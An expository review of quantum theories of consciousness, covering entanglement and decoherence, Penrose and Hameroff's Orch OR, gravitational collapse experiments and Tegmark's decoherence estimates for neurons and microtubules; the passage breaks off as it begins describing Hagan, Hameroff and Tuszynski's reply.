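# Quantum effects in the brain as a basis for consciousness: entangled molecules, light in neurons and panpsychism

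## What a quantum account of consciousness has to show

Quantum theories of consciousness hold that conscious experience depends on quantum states in the brain. Their proponents disagree about what carries those states, and the candidates include electrons in the protein tubes that stiffen a neuron, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons, and the very faint light that living cells emit. The subject's poor reputation is partly deserved. The philosophers Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, complain that much of the literature uses words such as "entanglement" and "collapse" without giving them a precise physical meaning. Harald Atmanspacher leaves such work out of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004, revised 2024). Proposals deserve a closer look if they name a carrier and an experiment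 that could count against them.

### Two problems about experience

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) separated the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems concern how the brain performs functions, such as telling stimuli apart, directing attention, reporting its own states and passing from sleep to waking. Finding a good enough mechanism solves an easy problem, though that may take a century or two. The hard problem is why experience accompanies physical processes at all, so that there is something it is like to see red or smell mothballs. Chalmers compares the case with genetics, where someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asks why it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". He sees no such mistake in granting a complete account of how the brain sorts and reports colours and still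 asking why anybody experiences them. Daniel Dennett, among others, disagreed and held that nothing is left to explain once the functions have been explained.

The binding problem is the question of how activity spread over many neurons yields one unified experience. Separate visual pathways handle the colour and shape of a cup, yet a person sees one cup. *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999) traces the problem back to Kant, who called the mind's activity of relating its contents to one another "synthesis". In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed a classical answer, in which neurons that represent features of the same object oscillate in step, between 35 and 75 times a second. Chalmers objected that this might explain how information about the cup is brought together for later use without explaining why anyone experiences the result. He also suspected that much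 binding happens unconsciously. Some quantum theorists think entanglement might explain the unity of experience, because an entangled system has a joint state that cannot be divided among its parts.

### Spin, superposition and the singlet

Spin is the quantum angular momentum of a particle such as an electron or an atomic nucleus, and it makes the particle a tiny magnet. In the simplest case, which covers electrons, protons and phosphorus nuclei, a measurement along any direction has just two possible results. Write |↑⟩ for the state that always gives "up" along the vertical and |↓⟩ for the state that always gives "down". Quantum mechanics also allows superpositions, states in which the spin is in a combination of the two alternatives and not simply in one of them:

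|→⟩ = (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 and |←⟩ = (|↑⟩ − |↓⟩)/√2

The square of each coefficient gives a probability, so both of these states give "up" half the time. When measured horizontally, |→⟩ always gives "right" and |←⟩ always gives "left", whereas a batch of spins, half of them up and half down, gives right and left equally often. A spin in either superposition is therefore not simply up or down with nobody knowing which. The two superpositions differ only in the sign between their terms, which is the simplest example of a phase. Coherence is a fixed phase relation between the alternatives in a superposition, which lets them interfere. Here the interference cancels one of the two horizontal results.

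Entanglement takes at least two systems. Let |↑↓⟩ mean that spin A is up and spin B is down. The singlet is the state

|ψ⟩ = (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

An experimenter who measures A along the vertical gets "up" half the time, and B then always gives "down". The other half of the time A gives "down" and B gives "up". Each spin alone looks like a fair coin, and the two always disagree. For the horizontal direction, substitute |↑⟩ = (|→⟩ + |←⟩)/√2 and |↓⟩ = (|→⟩ − |←⟩)/√2 and multiply out. The terms in |→→⟩ and |←←⟩ cancel, which leaves

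|ψ⟩ = (|←→⟩ − |→←⟩)/√2

This has the same form as before, as it does for every other direction. A lone spin in a state such as |→⟩ has some direction along which its result is certain, but neither spin in a singlet does. Only the relation between their results is certain, and no description that gives each spin its own state can reproduce it.

Opposite results are nothing strange by themselves. Put the two gloves of a pair in separate boxes, and opening one box reveals what is in the other. Perhaps each spin likewise leaves the source with a hidden list of answers, one for every direction. John Bell showed in 1964 that experiment could test this idea, and in 1969 Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt gave the test its usual form, known by their initials as CHSH. One experimenter, Alice, measures A along either of two directions, a or a′, and picks at random each time. Bob does the same to B with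 directions b and b′. They score "up" as +1 and "down" as −1. Write E(a,b) for the average product of their scores when Alice picks a and Bob picks b. The test quantity is

S = E(a,b) − E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) + E(a′,b′)

Suppose that each spin carries preset results and that Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's result. Then every pair has four fixed numbers, x and x′ for A, y and y′ for B, each of them +1 or −1, and the pair contributes x(y − y′) + x′(y + y′) to the total. One of the two brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2 in size, which is the classical limit. For the singlet, quantum mechanics predicts E = −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. With a at 0°, a′ at 90°, b at 45° and b′ at 135°, each of the four terms adds −0.707, and S is −2.83. Its size, 2√2, is the most that quantum mechanics allows. Experiments on photons, electrons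 and atoms have repeatedly given values above 2, which rules out preset results of this kind.

Entanglement does not let Alice send Bob a message. If she measures her spin along the vertical, Bob's spin ends up |↑⟩ half the time and |↓⟩ the other half, so he gets 50:50 results at any angle he measures. He gets the same 50:50 results if she measures along the horizontal or does nothing. They can see the correlation only by comparing their records, which requires an ordinary channel such as a telephone. Likewise, entanglement between molecules in two neurons could make chance events in the two cells coincide, but it could not carry a signal from one neuron to the other.

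Decoherence is the loss of observable coherence as a system becomes correlated with its surroundings. When a spin inside a cell is in the state |→⟩, passing water molecules and ions move very slightly differently depending on whether the spin is up or down, and so become entangled with it. The phase relation still exists, but it is spread over too many particles to track, so measurements on the spin alone give the same results as an ordinary mixture of up and down spins. Entanglement between two particles is lost in the same way. The rate depends on how strongly the system interacts with its surroundings, and estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude.

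### Which way the dependence runs

*Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) describes the textbook picture, in which the state of a system (its wave function) changes in two different ways. Most of the time it evolves smoothly and deterministically under the Schrödinger equation, but when a measurement occurs it collapses at random into one definite state. Physicists have never agreed on what counts as a measurement. Decoherence does not settle the question, because it explains why interference disappears but on most readings does not explain why an experimenter sees a single result.

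The idea that consciousness plays a special role in quantum measurement is almost as old as quantum theory. John von Neumann argued that the line between observer and observed could be drawn anywhere between the instrument and the observer's brain without changing the predictions. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer gave the observer's consciousness an essential role in 1939, and Eugene Wigner made the case most forcefully in 1961. Wigner imagined a friend who watches for a flash of light. Under the Schrödinger equation alone, the friend enters a superposition of having seen the flash and not having seen it, and remains in it until Wigner asks what the friend saw. Wigner found this absurd for a conscious person and concluded that conscious beings must play a role in quantum mechanics that instruments do not. He later abandoned this view, partly because of the physicist Dieter Zeh's work on decoherence.

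Wigner proposed that consciousness collapses the wave function. Most current proposals hold instead that quantum events in the brain produce consciousness or are moments of it. The best known is Penrose's, in which collapse happens by itself and conscious experience results. Support for one view is not support for the other. Chalmers and McQueen, who have revived Wigner's idea as a research programme, say they are not trying to solve the hard problem. They want to know what consciousness does, whatever its origin. Their work also shows that the simplest version of the idea fails. In that version consciousness can never enter a superposition, which amounts to measuring the brain constantly. Constant measurement freezes a quantum system (the quantum Zeno effect), so an unconscious brain could never wake up. They therefore turned to models in which collapse is gradual.

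In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles made one of the first proposals to name a site in the brain for quantum effects: the synapse, the junction between two neurons. When a nerve impulse arrives, the sending cell releases a packet of chemical transmitter only some of the time. Beck and Eccles proposed that the release is triggered by tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. They calculated that quantum effects would outweigh thermal effects if the particle's effective mass were below about ten electron masses. Their model gave release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which matches observation. Eccles then proposed that a mental intention acts by briefly raising the probability of release.

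Nothing in the model supports that last step, in which the mind acts on a quantum event, an idea that puts Eccles closer to Wigner than to Penrose. Klaus Hepp raised a separate difficulty with the physics. Uncoordinated random events at single synapses should produce a noisy network, but mental activity accompanies the organised firing of thousands of neurons. Beck later suggested ways in which order might arise from the noise, but Atmanspacher regards the problem as unsolved.

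### Quantum effects in living things

Every brain process is quantum in a trivial sense, because quantum mechanics governs every chemical bond. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) ask a stricter question about biology in general, which is whether explaining an observation requires a particular quantum resource, such as tunnelling or spin coherence, because a classical or semiclassical account would get it wrong. For the brain, the strong claim is that coherence or entanglement does something there that no classical process could do. Ma and Wang add a still stronger claim, which they consider the distinctive one, that certain quantum variables help determine or realise experience itself rather than merely helping to make it possible.

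Outside the brain, the evidence for quantum effects is strongest in two cases. The firmer one concerns enzymes that move hydrogen from one molecule to another. Classically, heat lifts the hydrogen over an energy barrier. If the hydrogen instead tunnels through the barrier, its mass matters a great deal, so experimenters replace it with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, and compare the reaction rates. Ratios too large for a single classical barrier, or ratios that hardly change with temperature, point to tunnelling. The case is strongest where pressure, viscosity and mutations in the enzyme all change the measurements as a tightly constrained model predicts. Mistakes are still possible because an enzyme works in several steps, and if a different step becomes the slowest, the ratio can change without any change in tunnelling.

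The other case is the magnetic sense of birds. On the leading hypothesis, light moves an electron from one molecule to another, probably in a protein called cryptochrome. This leaves a radical pair, two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The pair oscillates between the singlet state, in which the two spins cancel, and the three triplet states, in which they add. Nearby nuclei and the Earth's magnetic field both alter this oscillation. The energy of a spin in the Earth's field is millions of times smaller than the thermal energy of a molecule, so the field is almost certainly too weak to force an ordinary reaction one way or the other. But it can change the proportion of singlets at the moment the pair reacts, and singlets and triplets lead to different products. Gassab and colleagues consider the mechanism viable but list open questions, including the identity of the radicals, their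 lifetime in natural light, and how the altered chemistry produces a nerve signal. Some animals may instead rely on magnetite, a magnetic mineral.

Photosynthesis once looked like a third success. Laser experiments revealed oscillations in light-harvesting proteins, and many researchers interpreted them as electronic coherence that helps energy travel. But molecular vibrations can produce similar oscillations, and researchers still dispute whether coherence does anything useful in a living leaf. Any claim about the brain that rests on a suggestive signal could be mistaken in the same way.

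### Four tests for a proposal

Ma and Wang set three criteria for a quantum theory of consciousness. The process must be physically feasible in warm, wet tissue that interacts strongly with its surroundings. Some principle must connect the process to the character of experience. The theory must also make predictions that distinguish it from classical mechanisms and rival theories. They concluded in April 2026 that no current proposal convincingly satisfies all three. Their feasibility criterion covers both whether a quantum state survives and whether it influences neurons. These questions are best asked separately, because one condition often holds without the other.

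How long a quantum state must stay coherent depends on what the theory needs it to do. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and recognizing a scene takes a few hundred milliseconds. A theory that needs one coherent state to span a whole perception therefore needs a carrier that is exceptionally well protected from its surroundings. A state that lasts a microsecond or less can still matter if it affects a chemical reaction before it decays, as happens in radical pairs.

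A quantum account of consciousness has to show that the quantum effect changes what neurons do. Neurons influence one another mainly through electrical impulses and transmitter release, which depend on ion channels, calcium and voltage. A quantum state that affects none of these plays no part in that signalling, however long it lasts. The effect also has to grow from molecules to whole populations of cells, a step that Beck and Eccles had difficulty explaining.

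A quantum account has to explain the evidence better than a classical one does. Synchrony between distant neurons is not evidence of entanglement, because ordinary neural connections routinely produce it. Useful experiments change a quantum variable and as little else as possible, for example by replacing an isotope with one that has a different nuclear spin. But the isotopes also differ in mass, which has classical effects. A CHSH value above 2 from living tissue would establish entanglement, though it is hard to see how anyone would make the measurements.

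*Does it explain why there is experience?* Chalmers's argument against Crick and Koch would still apply if their oscillations were replaced with collapsing superpositions or entangled nuclei, because one could still ask why those should feel like anything. A proposal that passed the other three tests while failing this one would be a major discovery about how brains work, but it would leave the hard problem unsolved. Classical theories face the same problem, but they did not introduce new physics to solve it. Some proponents of quantum accounts respond by adopting panpsychism, the view that experience is a fundamental and widespread feature of the physical world. On this view, quantum events in the brain need not create experience from nothing.

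## Penrose and Hameroff: collapse in microtubules

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is the best-known quantum theory of consciousness, and it has drawn criticism for about thirty years. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed it in the mid-1990s. They hold that tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, enters large quantum superpositions inside neurons, that gravity causes these superpositions to collapse, and that each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Penrose supplied the theory of collapse and the reason for including it. Hameroff had worked on microtubules for years, and after reading Penrose's first book on the mind he suggested that the collapse might happen there.

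### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of mechanical rules is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it leaves some true statements unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also covers computer programs that print out theorems, because such a program amounts to a set of mechanical rules.

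The philosopher John Lucas based an argument about minds on this in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that everything a mathematician can establish about arithmetic comes from running some program F. Gödel's method turns F into a sentence, G(F). If F is consistent, G(F) is true but F cannot prove it. The mathematician trusts her own reasoning, so she takes F to be consistent, and by following Gödel she sees that G(F) is true. She has established something that F cannot, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concluded that no program captures human mathematical understanding.

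On this view, no digital computer can understand anything, whatever its speed or program. Penrose also holds that understanding requires awareness, so he denies that running a program could make a machine conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by strength and place this one among those that would make such consciousness strictly impossible.

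The standard reply is that the mathematician cannot know F to be consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows her only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. To get beyond F she has to know that F is consistent, but F would be a complete specification of her own reasoning, which nobody has written down and which might be far too long to survey. She may feel confident that it is consistent, but a program could also assume its own consistency without being able to prove it. Marvin Minsky added that people believe many false things, so human reasoning may not be consistent. Penrose answered that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, and that the argument concerns what they can establish in principle. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument think it fails.

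If Penrose's Gödel argument succeeded, the brain would have to use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one. The Schrödinger equation is computable, so a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. Textbook collapse is random, and adding randomness to a program does not give it insight. Penrose therefore needed new physics, and he looked for it in collapse because he regards quantum theory as incomplete there. The two halves of Orch OR, the Gödel argument and the claim that collapses in microtubules are moments of experience, are fairly independent, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

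### Collapse by gravity

Penrose's objective reduction makes collapse a physical event that needs no observer. In general relativity, mass curves space and time. A speck of dust in a superposition of two places therefore produces a superposition of two slightly different spacetimes. The Schrödinger equation describes change over time, but there is no exact way to match up the moments of one spacetime with those of the other. Penrose treats this mismatch as an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition. In quantum mechanics a state with uncertain energy has a limited lifetime, as an unstable atomic nucleus does. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give the average lifetime as

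τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of what remains when one of the two mass distributions is subtracted from the other. If the alternatives are two copies of the same rigid object, E_G is the energy needed to pull the copies from complete overlap to their actual separation against their gravitational attraction. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula earlier by a different route, so physicists call it the Diósi–Penrose criterion.

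Because ħ is fixed, a larger E_G means a shorter lifetime. For a compact object of mass m displaced by about its own radius a, E_G is roughly Gm²/a, where G is Newton's gravitational constant, so doubling the mass quadruples the energy. A carbon nucleus, with a mass of 2×10⁻²⁶ kg and a radius of about 2.5×10⁻¹⁵ m, has an E_G of about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules and a lifetime of about 10¹³ seconds, or some 300,000 years. Hameroff and Penrose calculate that a superposition of a ten-kilogram cat alive and dead would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. This would explain why physicists see superpositions of atoms but not of cats.

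The formula gives only an average time to collapse, which Hameroff and Penrose compare to the half-life of a radioactive atom. It does not determine which alternative survives. Penrose needs that choice to be non-computable, meaning neither random nor the output of any algorithm. Non-computability is what first interested him in collapse, but no one has written down a law for it.

### From tubulin to a conscious moment

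The wall of a microtubule consists of thirteen parallel columns of tubulin. Each tubulin is a pair of joined proteins, shaped roughly like a peanut, and has six neighbours. Microtubules serve as scaffolding in cells and as tracks along which motor proteins haul cargo. Hameroff had argued since the 1980s that they also process information, with each tubulin switching between two states according to the states of its neighbours.

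Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, describes a repeating cycle. Each tubulin contains a water-repelling pocket in which electrons can shift between two positions, and their position determines which of two shapes the protein takes. If the electrons are in a superposition, so is the shape, and the tubulin becomes a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. The superposition spreads to other tubulins, and through gap junctions (channels that join some neurons directly) to other cells. Until it collapses, the processing is unconscious. At the threshold the whole superposition collapses at once, leaving every tubulin in one definite state, and the person has a conscious moment. The new pattern then influences synapses and the firing of neurons by classical means, until another superposition builds up. Hameroff's example is a glimpse of a familiar woman who might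 be Amy, Betty or Carol. The three possibilities coexist in the tubulins for 25 milliseconds, and at the collapse you recognise Carol.

Tubulins must be shielded from their surroundings to stay in superposition that long. Hameroff proposed that a gel of actin, another structural protein, stiffens and loosens around the microtubules up to forty times a second, alternately isolating them and exposing them to the rest of the cell.

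If Penrose is right, gravity collapses superpositions everywhere, in rocks as well as brains. In ordinary matter, a superposition soon involves the surrounding atoms, whose displaced mass may contribute most of E_G, and the outcome is random. Hameroff and Penrose call such events proto-conscious at most. For a collapse to be "orchestrated", the tubulins must stay isolated until their own E_G causes it, and the superposition must carry organised information. In their account, synaptic input sets the starting pattern, and proteins attached at particular points along the microtubule tune its oscillations, changing the odds of each outcome.

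Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, support the theory. They liken unorchestrated collapses to musicians tuning their instruments separately, and orchestration to pendulum clocks on a shared wall, which fall into step because the wall carries vibrations between them. Physicists can describe this coupling mathematically, but Sergi and colleagues found no theoretical or computational study of how synaptic activity, membrane voltage or calcium would steer the quantum states in microtubules. The theory requires orchestration but still lacks a worked-out mechanism for it.

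The proposed link between microtubules and the firing of neurons is also weak. Hameroff and Penrose point to recordings from awake animals in which the voltage needed to fire a cortical neuron varies from one impulse to the next, and suggest that something inside the cell, such as microtubules, accounts for the variation. But a neuron's recent activity changes the state of its sodium channels, which can also shift the threshold, so the recordings do not favour a quantum explanation.

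### The tubulin numbers

Hameroff and Penrose chose a collapse time to match brain activity and calculated how many tubulins it would require. They set τ to 25 milliseconds, one cycle of the 40 Hz rhythm that many researchers associated with consciousness, which makes E_G about 4×10⁻³³ joules. As McQueen (2023) explains in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, they assumed that carbon nuclei in the tubulin are displaced by their own radius. At 10⁻⁴⁷ joules per nucleus, the collapse requires about 4×10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon atoms, so this rough calculation gives 4×10¹⁰ tubulins, compared with Hameroff and Penrose's figure of 2×10¹⁰. The difference is unimportant, since Diósi's and Penrose's conventions for E_G differ by a factor of 8π, or about 25.

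The nuclei are so far apart, compared with the distance each one moves, that their contributions add up, so the collapse time is inversely proportional to the number of tubulins. The brain has about 10¹⁹ tubulins, but estimates for a single neuron range from 10⁷ to 10⁹, so the total could be ten times higher or lower.

| Collapse time | What sets the time | Tubulins needed | Share of the brain's tubulins |
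|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | slow build-up of a faint sensation | 10⁹ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 ms | alpha rhythm | 5×10⁹ | 1 in 2 billion |
| 25 ms | 40 Hz rhythm | 2×10¹⁰ | 1 in 500 million |
| 10⁻⁷ s | megahertz oscillations in microtubules | about 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |

Hameroff gives the three slower cases, and Ma and Wang give the fastest. The last number, 10¹⁵, is a round figure, since strict proportion would make it 5×10¹⁵. For the 25-millisecond case, Hameroff assumed that a million tubulins took part in each neuron, which makes 20,000 neurons.

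The theory's weak point was that it required superpositions to last 25 milliseconds. In 2000 Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules last around 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his inputs, but their own estimates also fell far short of 25 milliseconds. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan later reported that single microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well at particular frequencies, including 8.9 megahertz. From 2014 Hameroff and Penrose based the collapse time on these oscillations. At ten million collapses a second, each superposition has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds.

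The change shortened the required time 250,000-fold and raised the number of entangled tubulins by a similar factor. At a million tubulins per neuron, 10¹⁵ tubulins would require a billion neurons, roughly 1% of the brain's total, to share a single quantum state. Larger entangled states are generally more fragile, because any part can interact with its surroundings and disrupt the whole, so the shorter time does not make the theory's conditions anywhere near 250,000 times easier to meet.

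It also left the theory with collapses far faster than anything in perception. Hameroff and Penrose use beats to explain the difference. When two notes have nearly the same pitch, the combined sound swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. Likewise, the combined oscillation of microtubules at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would swell and fade forty times a second. They suggest that this happens in a neuron's dendrites and cell body, where microtubules point in both directions and might oscillate at slightly different rates. They also suggest that the beats show up as brain rhythms on an EEG.

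Sergi and colleagues, though sympathetic, call the mechanism speculative. The frequencies would have to hold steady to within a few parts in ten million, in tissue whose temperature and chemistry keep changing. Adding two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency also gives another fast oscillation, whose strength rises and falls slowly. Something in the cell would have to respond to that rise and fall, as a radio receiver recovers speech from its carrier wave, and nobody has identified what that is. Beats also occur between classical oscillators, so finding them in neurons would not show that the oscillations are quantum.

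### Whether tubulin can switch

Laura McKemmish and colleagues challenged the theory's biology in 2009. The original theory needed each tubulin to switch quickly and coherently between two shapes. Citing studies of how microtubules assemble, they argued that tubulin cannot do this. Its known changes of shape depend on GTP, a molecule that cells break down for energy, and switching so many tubulins so often would take far too much of it. Electrons could not do the switching instead, because in the ring-shaped parts of tubulin that Hameroff had in mind, they are already spread around the whole ring and so do not have two distinct positions. They concluded that no revision based on known physics would let microtubules act as quantum computers.

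In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose drop changes in tubulin's shape from their theory. They acknowledge that coordinated movement of a protein's nuclei uses energy and generates heat, and they say their calculations were always based on electric dipoles, the slight separations of positive and negative charge produced when electrons shift. They estimate that an electron moving by a nanometre might push a nearby carbon nucleus a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), about the diameter of the nucleus, and they use no larger displacement in their calculations for tubulin. They now prefer magnetic dipoles, which come from electron spin and possibly nuclear spin.

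This deals with the energy problem but weakens the link to gravity. Spins are attractive because they interact weakly with their surroundings, but a spin can flip while moving almost no mass. Since E_G depends on displaced mass, such a state would take an extremely long time to collapse by Penrose's criterion. Hameroff and Penrose themselves describe the effect of spin on the position of nuclei as "less clear".

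### The search for collapse radiation

Objective reduction is a claim about all matter, so physicists can test it without a brain. Diósi went further than Penrose by writing equations for how collapse proceeds. In his version, collapse is a continual random process that jostles every particle slightly, and jostled charges give off radiation. The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the theory smears out each particle's mass. Some smearing is necessary because E_G would be infinite for a perfect point, making collapse instantaneous. Diósi came to treat R₀ as a free parameter that experiments could constrain. Penrose proposed using the actual spread of a nucleus's quantum state, which leaves nothing to adjust.

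Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. Over 62 days, they counted 576 gamma rays in the relevant energy range with a shielded germanium crystal, and expected 506 from known radioactivity. Penrose's rule makes R₀ about 0.05×10⁻¹⁰ m in germanium at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and their formula predicts roughly 140,000 counts for that value. To fit the data, R₀ has to be above 0.54×10⁻¹⁰ m, about eleven times Penrose's value. They concluded that Penrose's proposal was ruled out in its present formulation.

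The XENON Collaboration later searched for X-rays with a liquid-xenon dark-matter detector. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025), it reported a limit five times stricter than the previous best, which puts R₀ above 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ m, more than eight times the Gran Sasso value. The search also excluded, for the first time, the values originally proposed for continuous spontaneous localization, a rival collapse model without Penrose's gravitational criterion.

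Maaneli Derakhshani, Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR in 2022. A nucleus smeared over 0.54×10⁻¹⁰ m and displaced by only 2.5×10⁻¹⁵ m overlaps almost completely with its displaced copy, so E_G falls by a factor of about 10¹³. A 25-millisecond collapse would then need more than 10²³ tubulins instead of 2×10¹⁰, and a collapse in 10⁻⁷ seconds would need far more. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports their estimate for the whole brain as 10²⁰ tubulins.

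They also tried a displacement of about three nanometres, close to the size of a tubulin. That lowers the required number to 10¹², which the brain could supply, but they doubted that so much matter could stay coherent for 25 milliseconds. It would also require whole proteins to move, and Hameroff and Penrose had already abandoned the idea of much smaller movements. The team judged Orch OR highly implausible when based on the simplest collapse model, but did not rule out versions based on more elaborate models.

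McQueen agrees that the experiment refutes this variant but points out that Hameroff and Penrose never held it. They share Diósi's formula for the lifetime but not the equations that produce the radiation. Donadi and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that Penrose's formula yields the jostling if collapse happens at random and at a constant rate, like radioactive decay, a comparison Hameroff and Penrose had made themselves.

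Penrose's answer is that collapse acts retroactively. When a spread-out particle collapses, it becomes true that the particle was in roughly one place all along. It is never suddenly squeezed into that place, so it does not accelerate or radiate. Penrose has not put this idea into exact mathematical form. McQueen is willing to wait, because the models that do have exact equations run into spontaneous radiation and conflicts with relativity. Without such equations, nobody can calculate what retroactive collapse predicts beyond the lifetime formula, which makes the idea hard to test.

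Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Diósi and two other members of the 2021 team, narrow the experimenters' earlier claim in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* They say the experiment excluded only the combination of Diósi's equations with Penrose's value for R₀, and did not test the lifetime formula. Diósi's equations remain viable if R₀ is above the xenon limit. So do versions in which the jostling is weaker at high frequencies, but Curceanu and colleagues say anyone who proposes one must specify it and check it against other experiments.

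A direct test would put something heavy enough into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. In 2003, Penrose and collaborators proposed doing this with a tiny mirror. For a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kg, Donadi and colleagues calculate that the superposition would last between 2 and 13 milliseconds. The experimenters would have to shield the mirror from heat and vibration for at least that long, or ordinary decoherence would destroy the interference first. No one has yet managed this.

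## How long can a quantum state last in a brain?

A microtubule sits in salt water at 37 °C, without the shielding from heat and vibration that an experimenter can give a tiny mirror. Orch OR works only if decoherence in microtubules is slower than Penrose's collapse, and other proposals for quantum states in the brain face a similar condition. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999, in print 2000) calculated decoherence times for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and for an electrical disturbance in a microtubule. Most of the later argument is about the microtubule case.

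### A neuron that fires and does not fire

The inside of a resting axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's impulses, is about 0.07 volts below the outside. When the neuron fires, sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 0.03 volts above. The number of ions that cross is the charge needed to change the voltage, divided by the charge on one ion:

N = ε₀AΔU/(qh)

Here ε₀ is the electric constant, A the area of uninsulated membrane, ΔU the change in voltage, q the charge on an ion and h the thickness of the membrane. Tegmark took an axon 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface bare and a membrane 8 nanometres thick. That gives about 2×10⁶ ions, or a million to the nearest power of ten. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these sodium ions would be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres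 apart.

This state decoheres when a collision reveals which side of the membrane an ion is on. How precisely a collision locates an ion depends on the quantum wavelength of the particle that hits it. At body temperature, that wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres for water molecules and sodium ions, hundreds of times less than the thickness of the membrane, so one collision destroys the ion's superposition. Each ion collides roughly every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with a million ions the first collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whether the other particle is an ion or a water molecule. Even without collisions, the electrical pull between the displaced ions and their nearest neighbours would destroy the state in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

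The division by a million is correct for the state Tegmark considered, because a collision with any one of the ions is enough to destroy the superposition of firing and not firing. Some proponents of quantum brain dynamics, a theory in which the quantum state belongs to large numbers of aligned water molecules, nevertheless find the division strange. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* makes a better objection, which is that the relevant mass in that theory is far smaller than a water molecule's. Tegmark therefore did not analyse quantum brain dynamics, but this does not change his result for neurons.

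Tegmark suspected that people who describe parts of the brain as well isolated were confusing decoherence with friction. A grain of dust in water that is as heavy as ten billion water molecules loses about a ten-billionth of its momentum in each collision, so it needs something like ten billion collisions to slow down. But if the grain is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first molecule to bounce off it carries away nearly all the information about where it is, which destroys the superposition. A process can therefore run almost without friction and still lose coherence almost at once.

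### A kink in a microtubule

For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which the electric dipoles of the tubulins point one way on one side of a boundary and the opposite way on the other. A net charge collects at this boundary, called a kink, which travels along the tube. With 18 doubly charged calcium ions on each of the tube's thirteen columns, the net charge is about 940 electron charges.

Suppose the kink is in a superposition of two places a distance s apart. An ion in the surrounding fluid, at distance a, feels a slightly different force in the two cases. The difference is about Ngq²s/a³, where N is the number of charges in the kink and g is the Coulomb constant, 9×10⁹ in standard units. After a time τ, this has made a difference to the ion's momentum of Ngq²sτ/a³. Once that is larger than the ion's own spread in momentum, which is about √(mkT) for an ion of mass m at temperature T,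 the ion's motion depends measurably on where the kink is, and the superposition has decohered. Setting the two equal gives

τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(Ngq²s)

Tegmark put the microtubule's diameter D, 24 nanometres, in place of both a and s, which leaves

τ ~ D²√(mkT)/(Ngq²)

For a sodium ion at body temperature, √(mkT) is 1.3×10⁻²³ kg m/s. D² is 5.8×10⁻¹⁶ m², gq² is 2.3×10⁻²⁸ J m, and N is about 1,000. These values give 3×10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which Tegmark reports as 10⁻¹³. The calculation counts only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are almost as close.

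Speech, thought and voluntary movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, and a neuron fires in a millisecond or less. The kink takes about 5×10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, more than a million times longer than it could stay in superposition. By these figures both systems behave classically, and that would still be true if the inputs were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

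### Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski's corrections

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules? Decoherence and Biological Feasibility* (preprint 2000, published 2002). They agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, and said that Orch OR does not require such superpositions. They disputed the microtubule estimate.

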